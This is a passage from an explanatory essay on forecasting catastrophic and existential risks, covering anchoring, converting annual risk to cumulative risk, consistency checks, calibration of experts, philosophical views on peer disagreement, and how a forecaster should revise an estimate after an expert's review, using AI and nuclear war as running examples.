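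The wording of a question also affects specialists' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked AI experts about future milestones in two ways. One question asked for the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, and the other asked for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. Someone who answers "2060" to the first should answer "50%" when the second asks about 2060. The experts' answers did not agree in this way, and the researchers knew of no clear guidance on which wording gives more accurate forecasts.

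### Earlier forecasts as anchors

The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. A critic noted that four of the seven were 5% and suspected that the AI experts, whose median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, had been afraid to give a number far from that. This would be anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen.

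A participant who had put the risk at 22% thought the list of earlier forecasts had kept estimates down, because many people took Ord's and Carlsmith's figures for the extreme position and did not want to go higher. Another participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's steps and filled in their own numbers. But he added that the experts probably resembled the earlier forecasters and might have reached similar figures without seeing the list.

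An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, addressed whether the experts' high estimates came from the percentage format. The employee said the size of the format's effect on the public had surprised the team, but expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The critic answered that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Everything the employee had written would still be true if a switch to odds lowered the experts' estimates ten-thousandfold and the superforecasters' a thousandfold.

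The superforecasters' other answers count somewhat against this. They gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction caused by AI by 2030, so they were able to write very small numbers in the percentage format. The format could still have raised their estimates for 2100 by a smaller amount. To measure the anchoring directly, researchers could show half of a group of experts earlier forecasts clustered at 5% and show the other half forecasts clustered at 0.05%.

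### Years and centuries

The figure 0.38% has appeared twice in the cases so far, with very different meanings. It was Luisa Rodriguez's average for the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia in one year. It was also the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI over the whole period to 2100, about 78 years. If the yearly chance *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so Rodriguez's figure becomes:

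1 − (1 − 0.0038)⁷⁸ = 0.257, or about 26%

A reader who confused a 0.38% annual risk with a 0.38% total risk over 78 years would misjudge the total by a factor of nearly 70. Multiplying 0.38% a year by 78 gives 29.6%, which is close enough to the total for many purposes, but multiplying 2% a year by 78 gives an impossible 156%.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the forecaster knows what it is. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that relations between the two countries are so unstable that the yearly risk is 7.6%, and a 95% chance that there is no risk. The risk for the first year is still 0.38% (5% × 7.6%). Over 78 years, though, the total is only about 5%, because the exchange almost certainly happens if relations are unstable and never happens otherwise. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the risk for the first year but differ fivefold on the risk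 over 78 years, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's forecasts into yearly rates for 2023 to 2100. For extinction caused by AI, it gives a geometric mean of about 0.0055% a year, excluding answers of zero. Such rates are useful for comparing forecasts that cover different periods, but misleading as estimates for any particular year. At a constant yearly rate, the superforecasters' 0.38% risk from AI by 2100 would imply about 0.039% by 2030, which is 390 times what they forecast.

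The error from a misplaced decimal point in an annual probability also grows over time. In 2016, *The Atlantic* corrected an article that had presented an assumption from an economic model, a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, as a vetted scholarly estimate. But the correction gave the number as ".01", which is 1%. Over a century, 0.1% a year amounts to about 9.5%, and 1% a year amounts to 63%.

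### Which disaster, and whether the parts fit

Public discussion often compares forecasts of different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction next to a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things will go "really, really badly". Amodei's description covers many futures in which people survive. Similarly, the astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds in 2003 that present civilisation would survive the century, but many people could survive its collapse.

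Some of these swaps change a forecast in a predictable direction. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody should give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe. Extinction would also count as a catastrophe in the tournament if the deaths came within five years. But neither catastrophe nor existential catastrophe contains the other. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity could be followed by a full recovery, and a permanent world dictatorship could destroy humanity's potential without killing a tenth of it. A reviewer who sees one of these two terms used for the other can't correct the number without asking the forecaster what they meant.

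The definitions can also hide how much two people disagree. One reader of the tournament announcement compared the experts' median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100, 0.55%, with Ord's 0.1% for existential catastrophe from the same cause over a century. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so the experts and Ord disagree by more than the 5.5-fold difference between their figures.

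A person's forecasts for different dates must be consistent too. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, so the probability for 2050 can't be lower than the probability for 2030. But a participant in the tournament recalled people who gave a higher probability for 2030. Someone else apparently estimated that fewer than 100 more people would ever live.

When a forecaster splits a risk by cause, the total has to be at least as large as the largest part. If the list of causes is complete, the total also can't be larger than the sum of the parts. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens, which add up to about 0.46%. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. If one person had given these forecasts, more than half of the risk would have to come from other causes, and a reviewer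 could ask what they were. The gap may mean less for a group, because the medians for each cause don't have to add up to the median for the total.

Between 3% and 6% of the answers to four of the tournament's extinction questions were exactly zero, and most of these came from superforecasters. Taken literally, a forecast of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Some of these forecasters may have rounded down, which a reviewer can check by asking whether they would accept one in a billion.

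### Discounting an estimate for bias

A forecaster who distrusts their own reasoning may calculate a probability and then lower it. Liam Robins, a mathematics student who blogs about AI policy, did this in June 2025. He multiplied his probabilities for a series of claims about AI and got a 37.5% chance of "doom". He then reduced this to 3.38% by multiplying it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried.

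Robins called these multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and it multiplies the odds, not the probability. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, and multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. Robins would therefore have reached a figure about 50% higher if he had applied his multipliers correctly. A reader of the post noticed a larger problem, which is that the method could never produce an answer above 9%, even for someone who started out certain of disaster, because the three numbers multiply to 0.09.

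In the recorded debate *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, the podcast host Liron Shapira challenged each discount. He argued that humanity's survival so far is poor evidence, because people would have observed it whether extinction was two years away or a very long time away. He also cited forecasters and former officials who were worried, and complained that Robins had picked three reasons to lower the estimate and none to raise it. Robins weakened all three discounts during the debate, and his estimate rose to 8%.

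In 2026 Robins published a new estimate of 17.42%:

| | June 2025 | After the debate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discounting | 37.5% | 38% | 42.22% |
| Failed predictions of doom | × 0.75 | × 0.8 | Dropped |
| Superforecasters' estimates | × 0.2 | × 0.4 | 60% weight on 0.88% |
| Unworried insiders | × 0.6 | × 0.7 | Dropped |
| Result | 3.38% | 8% | 17.42% |

Most of the rise came from the change of method. Robins now took a weighted average of his own figure and the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2050. Applying the original discounts to the new starting point of 42.22% would have given only 3.8%. He acknowledged that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary and that he could have adjusted on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given about 5%.

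Critics clearly prompted the move to 8%, since Robins changed his numbers while talking to one of them. They may also have influenced the later change, but this is harder to establish. Robins dropped two of the discounts for reasons that resemble objections he had already heard. Shapira had attacked the argument from humanity's survival, and a government official had commented that Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know about new risks. But in his 2026 post, Robins doesn't credit either of them with changing his mind. He thanks Shapira for the list of claims and the invitation to debate, and attributes the change to a year of AI incidents, warnings from company leaders and what he calls his own political naivety. He also compares the new estimate with 3.38%, not the 8% he had reached in the debate.

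Removing a method that capped every answer at 9% was an improvement, whatever the true risk is, but it doesn't make 17.42% accurate. The superforecasters' 0.88% is the forecast that at least a tenth of humanity will die, while Robins' idea of doom can include a permanent dictatorship, so his average combines forecasts of two different outcomes.

Robins's reviewers also made mistakes. Shapira told him that moving from 3% to 8% was like moving from 50% to more than 90%. That change multiplies the odds by about 2.8, which would raise 50% only to 74%. A participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project said that the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, which Robins had used, was for literal extinction. Another reader pointed out that the definition also covered an unrecoverable collapse, and that the institute had selected those forecasters for their scepticism.

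### Testing the experts

Reviewers make numerical errors too, so it helps to know whose numbers to trust. The reef study described earlier found that professional background was a poor guide to accuracy. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts directly. In his "classical model", experts answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers use the results to weight each expert's answers to the questions that matter.

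For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below them. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored.

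Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions:

| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Half of the true answers fell outside B's ranges, so the ranges were much too narrow. The model multiplies each expert's calibration score by a measure of how informative their ranges are, because anyone can capture the true answers by giving very wide ranges. Informativeness varies much less than calibration, so A would get thousands of times B's weight, and many applications would exclude B. The model then uses these weights to combine the experts' probability distributions.

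Cooke and his colleagues have applied the method to subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions, and report that it usually beats giving every expert the same weight. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that they had used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When he left out one question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the others, the advantage was much less convincing. Cooke replied that this check is biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting that question. Abigail Colson and Cooke later ran tests that set aside larger groups of questions, and performance weights did better than equal weights in most studies.

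This is fairly good evidence for quantities that resemble the test questions. It is much weaker for extinction, because nobody knows which test questions would resemble it. A virologist can be well calibrated on infection rates and still have no special ability to judge whether a pandemic could kill everyone. With only ten or twenty test questions, luck can also strongly affect the weights.

### From one in ten to one in 10,000

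Cooke's test measures how experts use probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. Superforecasters also earned their reputation mostly by giving ordinary probabilities on questions that resolved within two years. Success at either is weak evidence that someone's forecasts of one in 10,000 are well calibrated.

A tenfold error is far easier to detect in forecasts of 10% than in forecasts of one in 10,000. If someone makes 100 independent forecasts of 10% and the true frequency is 1%, about one event will happen instead of ten. If someone makes 1,000 independent forecasts of one in 10,000, seeing no events is only about two and a half times as likely if the forecasts are right as it is if the true frequency is ten times higher. The 73 years without a nuclear exchange were similarly weak evidence.

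Very small probabilities also depend more on the chance that the whole argument is wrong. Suppose a forecaster estimates a risk of one in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.11%, eleven times the original estimate. The same doubt would only lower a forecast of 10% to 9.1%. Someone can be very good at weighing evidence about elections without having learned to allow for this, because it hardly affects their scores.

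A forecaster could practise on rare events with good statistics, such as plane crashes or deaths from lightning. This would teach them what one in 10,000 means, but it would mainly test whether they can remember or look up a frequency, and catastrophe forecasts have no such frequency. The institute employee who replied about the public survey said that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied" and that a project on it was under way.

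Good calibration on forecasts of around 10% is some evidence that a forecaster has useful habits, such as checking base rates and admitting mistakes. This is a reason to take their reasoning seriously, but not to assume that their forecast of a one in 10,000 risk is accurate to within a factor of ten.

### Who is likely to catch which error

A forecasting specialist is best placed to notice that someone has multiplied a probability by a factor meant for odds, or given a higher risk by 2030 than by 2050. They will also think to ask for the same estimate in another format. These checks don't require knowledge of the hazard, as a reader showed by catching Samotsvety's averaging mistake.

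A subject expert is more likely to know whether the inputs make sense. The formula for converting yearly risks can't show whether the rate put into it is reasonable, and it takes some knowledge of nuclear crises to judge whether the danger is spread evenly over time or concentrated in a few weeks. A specialist in the hazard can also judge whether a war that killed a tenth of humanity could plausibly lead to extinction. The official who questioned Robins' faith in government insiders offered this kind of knowledge.

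Assessing some errors takes both kinds of reviewer. A forecasting specialist can see that two discounts may count the same evidence twice. For example, superforecasters probably already allow for the long record of failed predictions of doom, so Robins' first set of discounts may have counted that record once directly and again through the superforecasters' estimates. How much the two discounts overlap depends on why the superforecasters gave low numbers, and finding that out requires reading their reasons about AI.

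It makes sense to have someone check the arithmetic, dates and definitions before a subject expert sees the forecast. Otherwise the expert may spend the review arguing against a number the forecaster never meant to give.

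## How far to move when an expert disagrees

A forecaster's and an expert's numbers may be far apart even after the two have agreed on definitions and checked the arithmetic. In the London case, the forecasters put a resident's risk of death at 24 micromorts and the nuclear expert put it at 370. Philosophers disagree about what someone should do in this position, and they mostly use simpler examples than nuclear war, such as horse races and restaurant bills.

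### Giving both opinions equal weight

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. They have equally good track records, and neither is tired, drunk or unusually confident tonight. Christensen thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. Philosophers call this the equal weight view. It applies to "epistemic peers", people who consider each other equally likely to be right about the question.

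Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the best-known argument for giving an equally good judge's opinion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend judge who won each of a long series of horse races. You start out thinking you are equally good at this, and nobody tells you who really won. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge. But you would have learned only that your friend often disagreed with you, which is no evidence that your friend made most of the mistakes.

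A forecaster who says 1% but concedes that an expert's 10% is equally well supported has no good reason to keep acting on the 1%. Christensen describes a similar case in which two doctors have the same evidence about a patient. The first gives one diagnosis a 65% probability, the second gives it 35%, and that diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. It would be wrong for the first doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion just as well.

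The main objection to equal weight is that it would leave people with hardly any convictions, since thoughtful people disagree about almost everything important. Elga answers that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so even before considering abortion, she would think Beth less likely than herself to get it right.

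Elga's reply applies readily to arguments about AI risk. Someone who expects rapid AI progress and thinks alignment is hard will believe that a typical sceptic is wrong about both, and can therefore decline to treat the sceptic as a peer on extinction risk. The sceptic can do the same. The reply explains how people can keep their convictions, but it doesn't help a forecaster work out whether their whole set of related beliefs is mistaken.

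Elga also considers a friend who says that each share of a modest bill is $280 when you get $28. You may reasonably trust your own answer more, because you would have said in advance that an absurd answer was probably a slip. But well-informed people often differ tenfold in their forecasts of catastrophe, so there the size of the gap alone is not a good reason to dismiss the other person.

Elga later conceded, in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), that equal weight can't be a universal rule. If a trusted adviser rejects the equal weight view, supporters who follow it must become less confident in the view itself. He instead favored adjusting one's opinion in response to disagreement on many subjects, but not on the question of how to handle disagreement.

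### Returning to the evidence

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a 20% probability for a hypothesis. One concludes that the probability is 20%, and the other concludes that it is 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly accepts that the person who read the evidence correctly may have some reason to move, but finds it implausible that both should move equally far.

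He also describes two people who misread evidence that supports only 30%. One says 70% and the other says 90%, so they settle on 80%. Under the equal-weight view, 80% is then reasonable, even though neither had good grounds for a high number before they met and neither brought new evidence. A forecaster and a reviewer who have overlooked the same safeguard are in this position.

Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, is that people should base their beliefs after a disagreement on all the evidence they now have, including both the original evidence and how each of them responded to it. This is hard to apply because misreading the evidence usually feels the same as reading it correctly. If both people claim to have read it better, neither will move. Still, the view gives a forecaster a good reason to go back to the evidence with the reviewer before compromising on a number.

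### Letting an authority decide

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski recommends more deference than equal weight. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that when someone is an authority for you, the fact that they believe something should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. If the authority is more reliable than you, you will do worse on average by following them only when you agree than by always following them. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous.

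Elga would believe a weather forecaster who predicted snow, but if she predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, partly because nobody can be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers.

Partial deference requires knowing what the expert is better at. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who have more information from experts who are better at judging what the information supports, and Elga draws the same distinction. If your weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain but doesn't know that you have seeded the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew, rather than her 5%, however good her judgment is. In symbols, if her probabilities are P′ and your extra information is X, your probability for an event H should be P′(H | X).

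The London forecasters could have applied this rule, because they knew that their readers planned to leave early and Scoblic didn't know this. Someone who trusted his judgment completely should therefore have adopted his corrected total of about 132 micromorts instead of 370.

Complete deference is easiest to justify for specific facts. A forecaster told by a specialist that London has almost no missile defence can simply accept it. Complete deference is much harder to justify for the probability that a nuclear war would spread, because no specialist has a record of getting such probabilities right.

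### What the rules do to the London figures

Equal weight doesn't tell a forecaster what number to write down. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) complained that its defenders had given no precise rule for revising probabilities. Weber, another philosopher, reports that people usually take it to mean the arithmetic mean, although Elga says that his view does not in general call for averaging. The table shows what several rules would give a forecaster who starts at 24 micromorts, first with Scoblic's published figure and then with the corrected one:

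| Rule | Expert at 370 | Expert at 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original estimate | 24 | 24 |
| Move 30% of the way in log-odds | 55 | 40 |
| Move halfway in log-odds (geometric mean) | 94 | 56 |
| Move 30% of the way in probability | 128 | 56 |
| Move halfway in probability (arithmetic mean) | 197 | 78 |
| Adopt the expert's estimate | 370 | 132 |

In laboratory studies of advice, people move about 30% of the way toward the advice they receive. With the published figure, whether a forecaster moves in probability or log-odds matters more than whether they move 30% or half of the way, because moving 30% in probability gives a higher result than moving halfway in log-odds. The arithmetic mean suits a forecaster who thinks one estimate is right but can't tell which, and the geometric mean suits one who thinks both are rough guesses, equally likely to be several times too high or too low.

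Correcting the misunderstanding about evacuation matters about as much as the choice of rule. It lowers the geometric mean from 94 to 56, almost the same result as moving only 30% of the way towards the uncorrected figure.

A forecaster with several reviewers should average all the estimates at once, because averaging them in one at a time makes the result depend on their order. Suppose someone at 30% hears an estimate of 50% and then one of 80%, and moves halfway each time. They end at 60%, but would have ended at 52.5% if they had heard the 80% estimate first. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, list this dependence on order among several faults of averaging.

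### When two estimates support a higher one

The same philosophers object that an average can never be higher than the highest estimate or lower than the lowest. Suppose two people watch a horse race separately, and each is 80% sure that Horse A won. Averaging their estimates gives 80%, but both should become more confident when they compare notes, because it would be a coincidence if they had both made the same mistake.

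Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead. If two people each say 80%, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if you think the other person's chance of reporting a probability *q* is proportional to *q* when the claim is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false. The other person's report then multiplies your odds by *q*/(1 − *q*).

In this simple form, the rule treats 50% as the neutral answer, which makes it useless for rare catastrophes. It would count both London estimates as strong evidence of safety and combine them into less than 0.01 micromorts. Easwaran and colleagues therefore let people who share background knowledge use a different neutral point. In odds, the rule for two people becomes:

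combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / shared starting odds

Suppose two specialists both begin with a 1% probability that a pathogen will cause a pandemic. They separately collect evidence, after which one says 3% and the other says 10%. The first has found evidence that multiplies the odds by about 3.1, and the second has found evidence that multiplies them by 11. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the combined odds are:

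1/99 × 3.1 × 11 = 0.34, or a probability of about 25%

The arithmetic mean would be 6.5% and the geometric mean of the odds about 5.5%. Both are too low here, because each specialist has found something the other doesn't know.

This result holds only if the evidence is independent. Suppose the first specialist moved from 1% to 3% after reading a laboratory report, and the second read the same report, found further evidence, and arrived at 10%. The second specialist already has all the evidence, so the right forecast is 10%. Multiplying the two specialists' updates would count the report twice.

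The error from treating overlapping opinions as independent grows quickly with the number of experts. If ten experts each moved from 1% to 3% because of ten independent discoveries, their combined evidence would support a probability of 99.9%. If they all moved because they had read the same report, it would support only 3%. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving partly dependent opinions less weight, so that five opinions with as much evidence behind them as three independent ones would each get a weight of three-fifths. If the ten experts' opinions were equivalent to two independent ones, the combined probability would be about 9%. Nobody has a simple formula for how much the opinions of real experts overlap.

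In the London case, the forecasters preferred a baseline of 0.13% a year for nuclear war, which implies about 4 micromorts in an ordinary month if their figures for the later steps are right. With that as the shared starting point, the rule would combine 24 and 370 into about 2,200 micromorts. But the forecasters and Scoblic had followed the invasion through the same news reports, so counting the invasion twice would account for much of this increase.

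People with identical evidence can still learn a little from agreeing. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who study the same data and both give a 55% chance of rain. Each thinks the data support either 60% or 40%, and is 75% confident that 60% is the correct reading. Their agreement makes a misreading less likely, which should raise their estimate to 58%. The estimate can't go above 60% however many colleagues agree, because neither reading of the data supports more than that.

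According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), laypeople can also sometimes use the multiplicative rule to resolve disagreements between experts. To do this for a forecast of catastrophe, they would need to know each expert's starting probability and which evidence the experts shared, but published estimates rarely include either.

### What should change an expert's weight

Elga offers no method for deciding how much to trust a particular adviser. He calls this a huge and difficult question, and says the answer depends on the subject. An adviser's forecasting record helps if someone has scored it, but only on questions like the ones it covers. Thirty years of work on nuclear weapons is a reason to trust someone's facts, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate.

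The experts' reasons for entering the field also matter. Suppose 1,000 scientists know equally little about a hazard, and 100 of them put the risk at 20% while the other 900 put it at 1%. If 30% of the worried scientists specialise in the hazard but only 1% of the others do, the field will have 39 members, 30 of whom put the risk at 20%. Even if nobody learns anything by joining, the median estimate will be 20% among the specialists, compared with 1% among all the scientists.

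A forecaster can use the method Easwaran and colleagues apply to an over-optimistic basketball fan. The forecaster estimates the number the specialist would probably have given without any special evidence, and counts only the difference from it. Suppose the forecaster says 1% and the specialist says 10%. If people entering the specialist's field typically believed 10% already, the specialist's number adds no evidence and the forecaster should stay at 1%. If they typically believed 5%, the forecaster should move to about 2%, and if they typically believed 1%, to 10%. The forecaster can roughly estimate this starting figure by asking specialists what they believed before they began working on the subject and what changed their minds.

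Some jobs instead reward people for being reassuring. Engineers may not want to think their product is dangerous, and officials may not want to admit a weapon in their care could go off by accident. By the same method, a warning from such a person should count for more. If people in a company typically put a risk at 0.1% and one of them says 1%, a forecaster who also started at 1% should move to about 9%, provided the employee's evidence is new to the forecaster.

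A survey of AI experts shows how strongly opinions can vary with occupation. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These were some of the averages:

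| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the experts' answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool people can control, and others saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. A forecaster who asked one expert from each cluster would get very different reviews, though the two groups agreed on some things. Even industry respondents agreed, on average, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

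The survey also measured what respondents knew about AI safety. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Those who knew less about such ideas tended to be less worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

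Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts to read, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed after any of them, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of the disagreement. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the months of argument in the tournament had a similar result.

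These figures can't show what AI experts in general believe. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Field also asked how much people agreed with statements instead of asking for probabilities, so the survey doesn't show how far apart the groups' forecasts would be.

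When experts disagree widely, a forecaster should give each one's estimate less weight. Suppose their estimates typically fall a factor of ten above or below the group's median. Then even if the median is right, a typical expert is wrong by a factor of ten. A forecaster who consults one of them learns much less than one might expect from the expert's credentials, and would do better to consult several who formed their views independently.

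### Scott Alexander and the tournament

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. In 2023 he read the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the superforecasters' median was about 0.4% and the experts' was 3%. He wrote that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat". He usually justified disagreeing with experts by saying that they had bad incentives or didn't understand probability, but neither reason seemed to apply here.

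He first looked for reasons to dismiss the results. He decided that the incentives did not explain them, because the organisers had mostly rewarded other things, such as good arguments and forecasts of nearer events. He also thought the participants were clearly competent, because both groups gave sensible answers wherever there was past data.

The forecasts may also have been out of date, since participants made them before the release of ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by 2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The estimated probability of an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus had meanwhile risen from 6% to 15%. Alexander calculated that a proportional rise would take the superforecasters' estimate to about 5%. But he doubted they would move even that far, since most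 of them already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would be dangerous.

He then described two ways to respond. On the inside view, he would consider the experts' opinions along with everything else and report whatever probability seemed right to him, even if it was still 33%. On the outside view, he would think of people who deny the moon landings and refuse to listen to experts. He wanted those people to defer to experts, so it seemed hypocritical not to do so himself.

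He settled on 20–25%, which he said was the lowest he could make himself believe. He had moved 27–43% of the way towards the experts' 3% in percentage points, much like people in advice experiments, but only 14–24% of the way in log-odds. His new estimate was still at least four times the 5% he thought was the most the tournament could justify.

Alexander didn't move further mainly because of an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was worried about AI. McCluskey reported that many superforecasters thought recent progress was mostly hype, and that one doubted an AI could ever understand causality. Alexander found these arguments poor. Kelly would approve of Alexander examining the reasons instead of just averaging the numbers. But McCluskey had dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants and already disagreed with the sceptics, so he may not have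 passed on their best arguments. Elga's horse-race argument is another reason for caution, because Alexander was partly judging the superforecasters' competence by their disagreement with him.

The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, which supports part of his complaint. It is much weaker evidence for an estimate above 20%, because the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and still gave a median of 3%.

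Alexander ended by joking that he was only following the example of the experts and superforecasters, who had also refused to change their minds. Their refusal doesn't support his 33% estimate, because both groups put the risk lower and disagreed about how much lower.

### From a review to a revised number

These arguments suggest that a forecaster who receives an expert's review should first check that both people are estimating the same event over the same period. The forecaster should then compare their probabilities for each step and ask for the reasons behind the largest difference. If this reveals any errors, the forecaster should correct them and recalculate before averaging the two forecasts. Only the remaining disagreement requires a judgment about how much to trust the expert.

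In the London case, correcting the misunderstanding about evacuation leaves two steps in dispute: the yearly chance of a nuclear exchange (0.8% against Scoblic's 1.25%) and the chance that London would then be hit (18% against his 65%). A forecaster might keep the 0.8%, because Scoblic's figure rests on his own rough estimate of the chance of a conventional war. The same forecaster might move halfway towards him in log-odds on the strike on London, where he knows more about Russian doctrine and how wars escalate. That gives 39% for this step. The new total for one month is:

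0.8% / 12 × 0.39 × 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.0051%, or about 51 micromorts

The estimate has roughly doubled. Another forecaster could reasonably choose different weights, but readers can see which of Scoblic's judgments produced the change and replace the 39% with their own number.

Working step by step also helps the forecaster avoid counting the same objection twice. Otherwise, the forecaster could accept part of Scoblic's view of escalation, then raise the estimate again because his total is still higher.

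The forecaster should record two estimates at the end. The first is their own impression, which changes only when a fact or an argument persuades them. The second is an all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to the views of people whose reasons did not persuade them. For example, learning that London has no missile defence should change both estimates, but learning only that a respected expert gives a much higher estimate should change just the second.

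Alexander mentions a similar compromise, in which people act on the outside view but keep their inside view intact so that others don't count the same opinions twice. Easwaran and colleagues give an example of this double counting. One person is 80% confident of something, and two others are each 60% confident. If all three have independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives 90%. But suppose the two at 60% have already talked and both moved to 69%. If the first person now multiplies in the odds from both new estimates, the result is 95%, because each of the two opinions has counted twice. Similarly, averaging Alexander's revised 20–25% with the tournament's results gives the tournament too much weight, because he has already moved towards it. His original 33% is more useful for averaging.

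Forecasters should base decisions on their all-things-considered estimate, but should also give reviewers and anyone pooling forecasts their own impression, unadjusted for other people's views. For example, a reader who wanted to combine Carlsmith's 5% with a sceptic's number couldn't tell how much the 5% already reflected the sceptic's view.

### When to decide on the range

Sometimes a forecaster doesn't need a single number, because every plausible number leads to the same decision. For a Londoner with 50 years left to live, 24 micromorts is an expected loss of about ten hours of life, and 370 is nearly a week. Someone who would rather lose two weeks of life than spend the month away should stay in London under either estimate.

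The choice of rule matters when the range includes the point at which the decision changes. Suppose a Londoner thinks a month away would be as bad as losing 60 hours of life, and that leaving would remove the whole risk. They should leave if the risk is above about 137 micromorts. With Scoblic's uncorrected figure, they should leave if they use the arithmetic mean (197) but stay if they use the geometric mean (94). But if they plan to leave at early signs of danger, the right figure to use is 132, which corrects a misunderstanding, and they should then stay under every rule in the table.

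If the range still includes the turning point after such corrections, the expected loss depends on the average probability, weighted by how much the person trusts each estimate, so high estimates matter a great deal. Someone who gives Scoblic's 370 a 30% chance of being right and the forecasters' 24 a 70% chance should act as if the risk were 128 micromorts. Preparing to leave and waiting for a clear warning sign may be better still, because it costs much less than moving out for a month based on a disputed number.

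Forecasters who publish for other people have another reason to give the range, because their readers would act at different levels of risk. A retired person with a cottage in Wales might leave London at 50 micromorts, while a nurse who would lose her job might stay at 300. If the forecasters publish only a compromise such as 94, neither reader can tell that the retired person would have stayed on one side's estimate and the nurse would have left on the other's.
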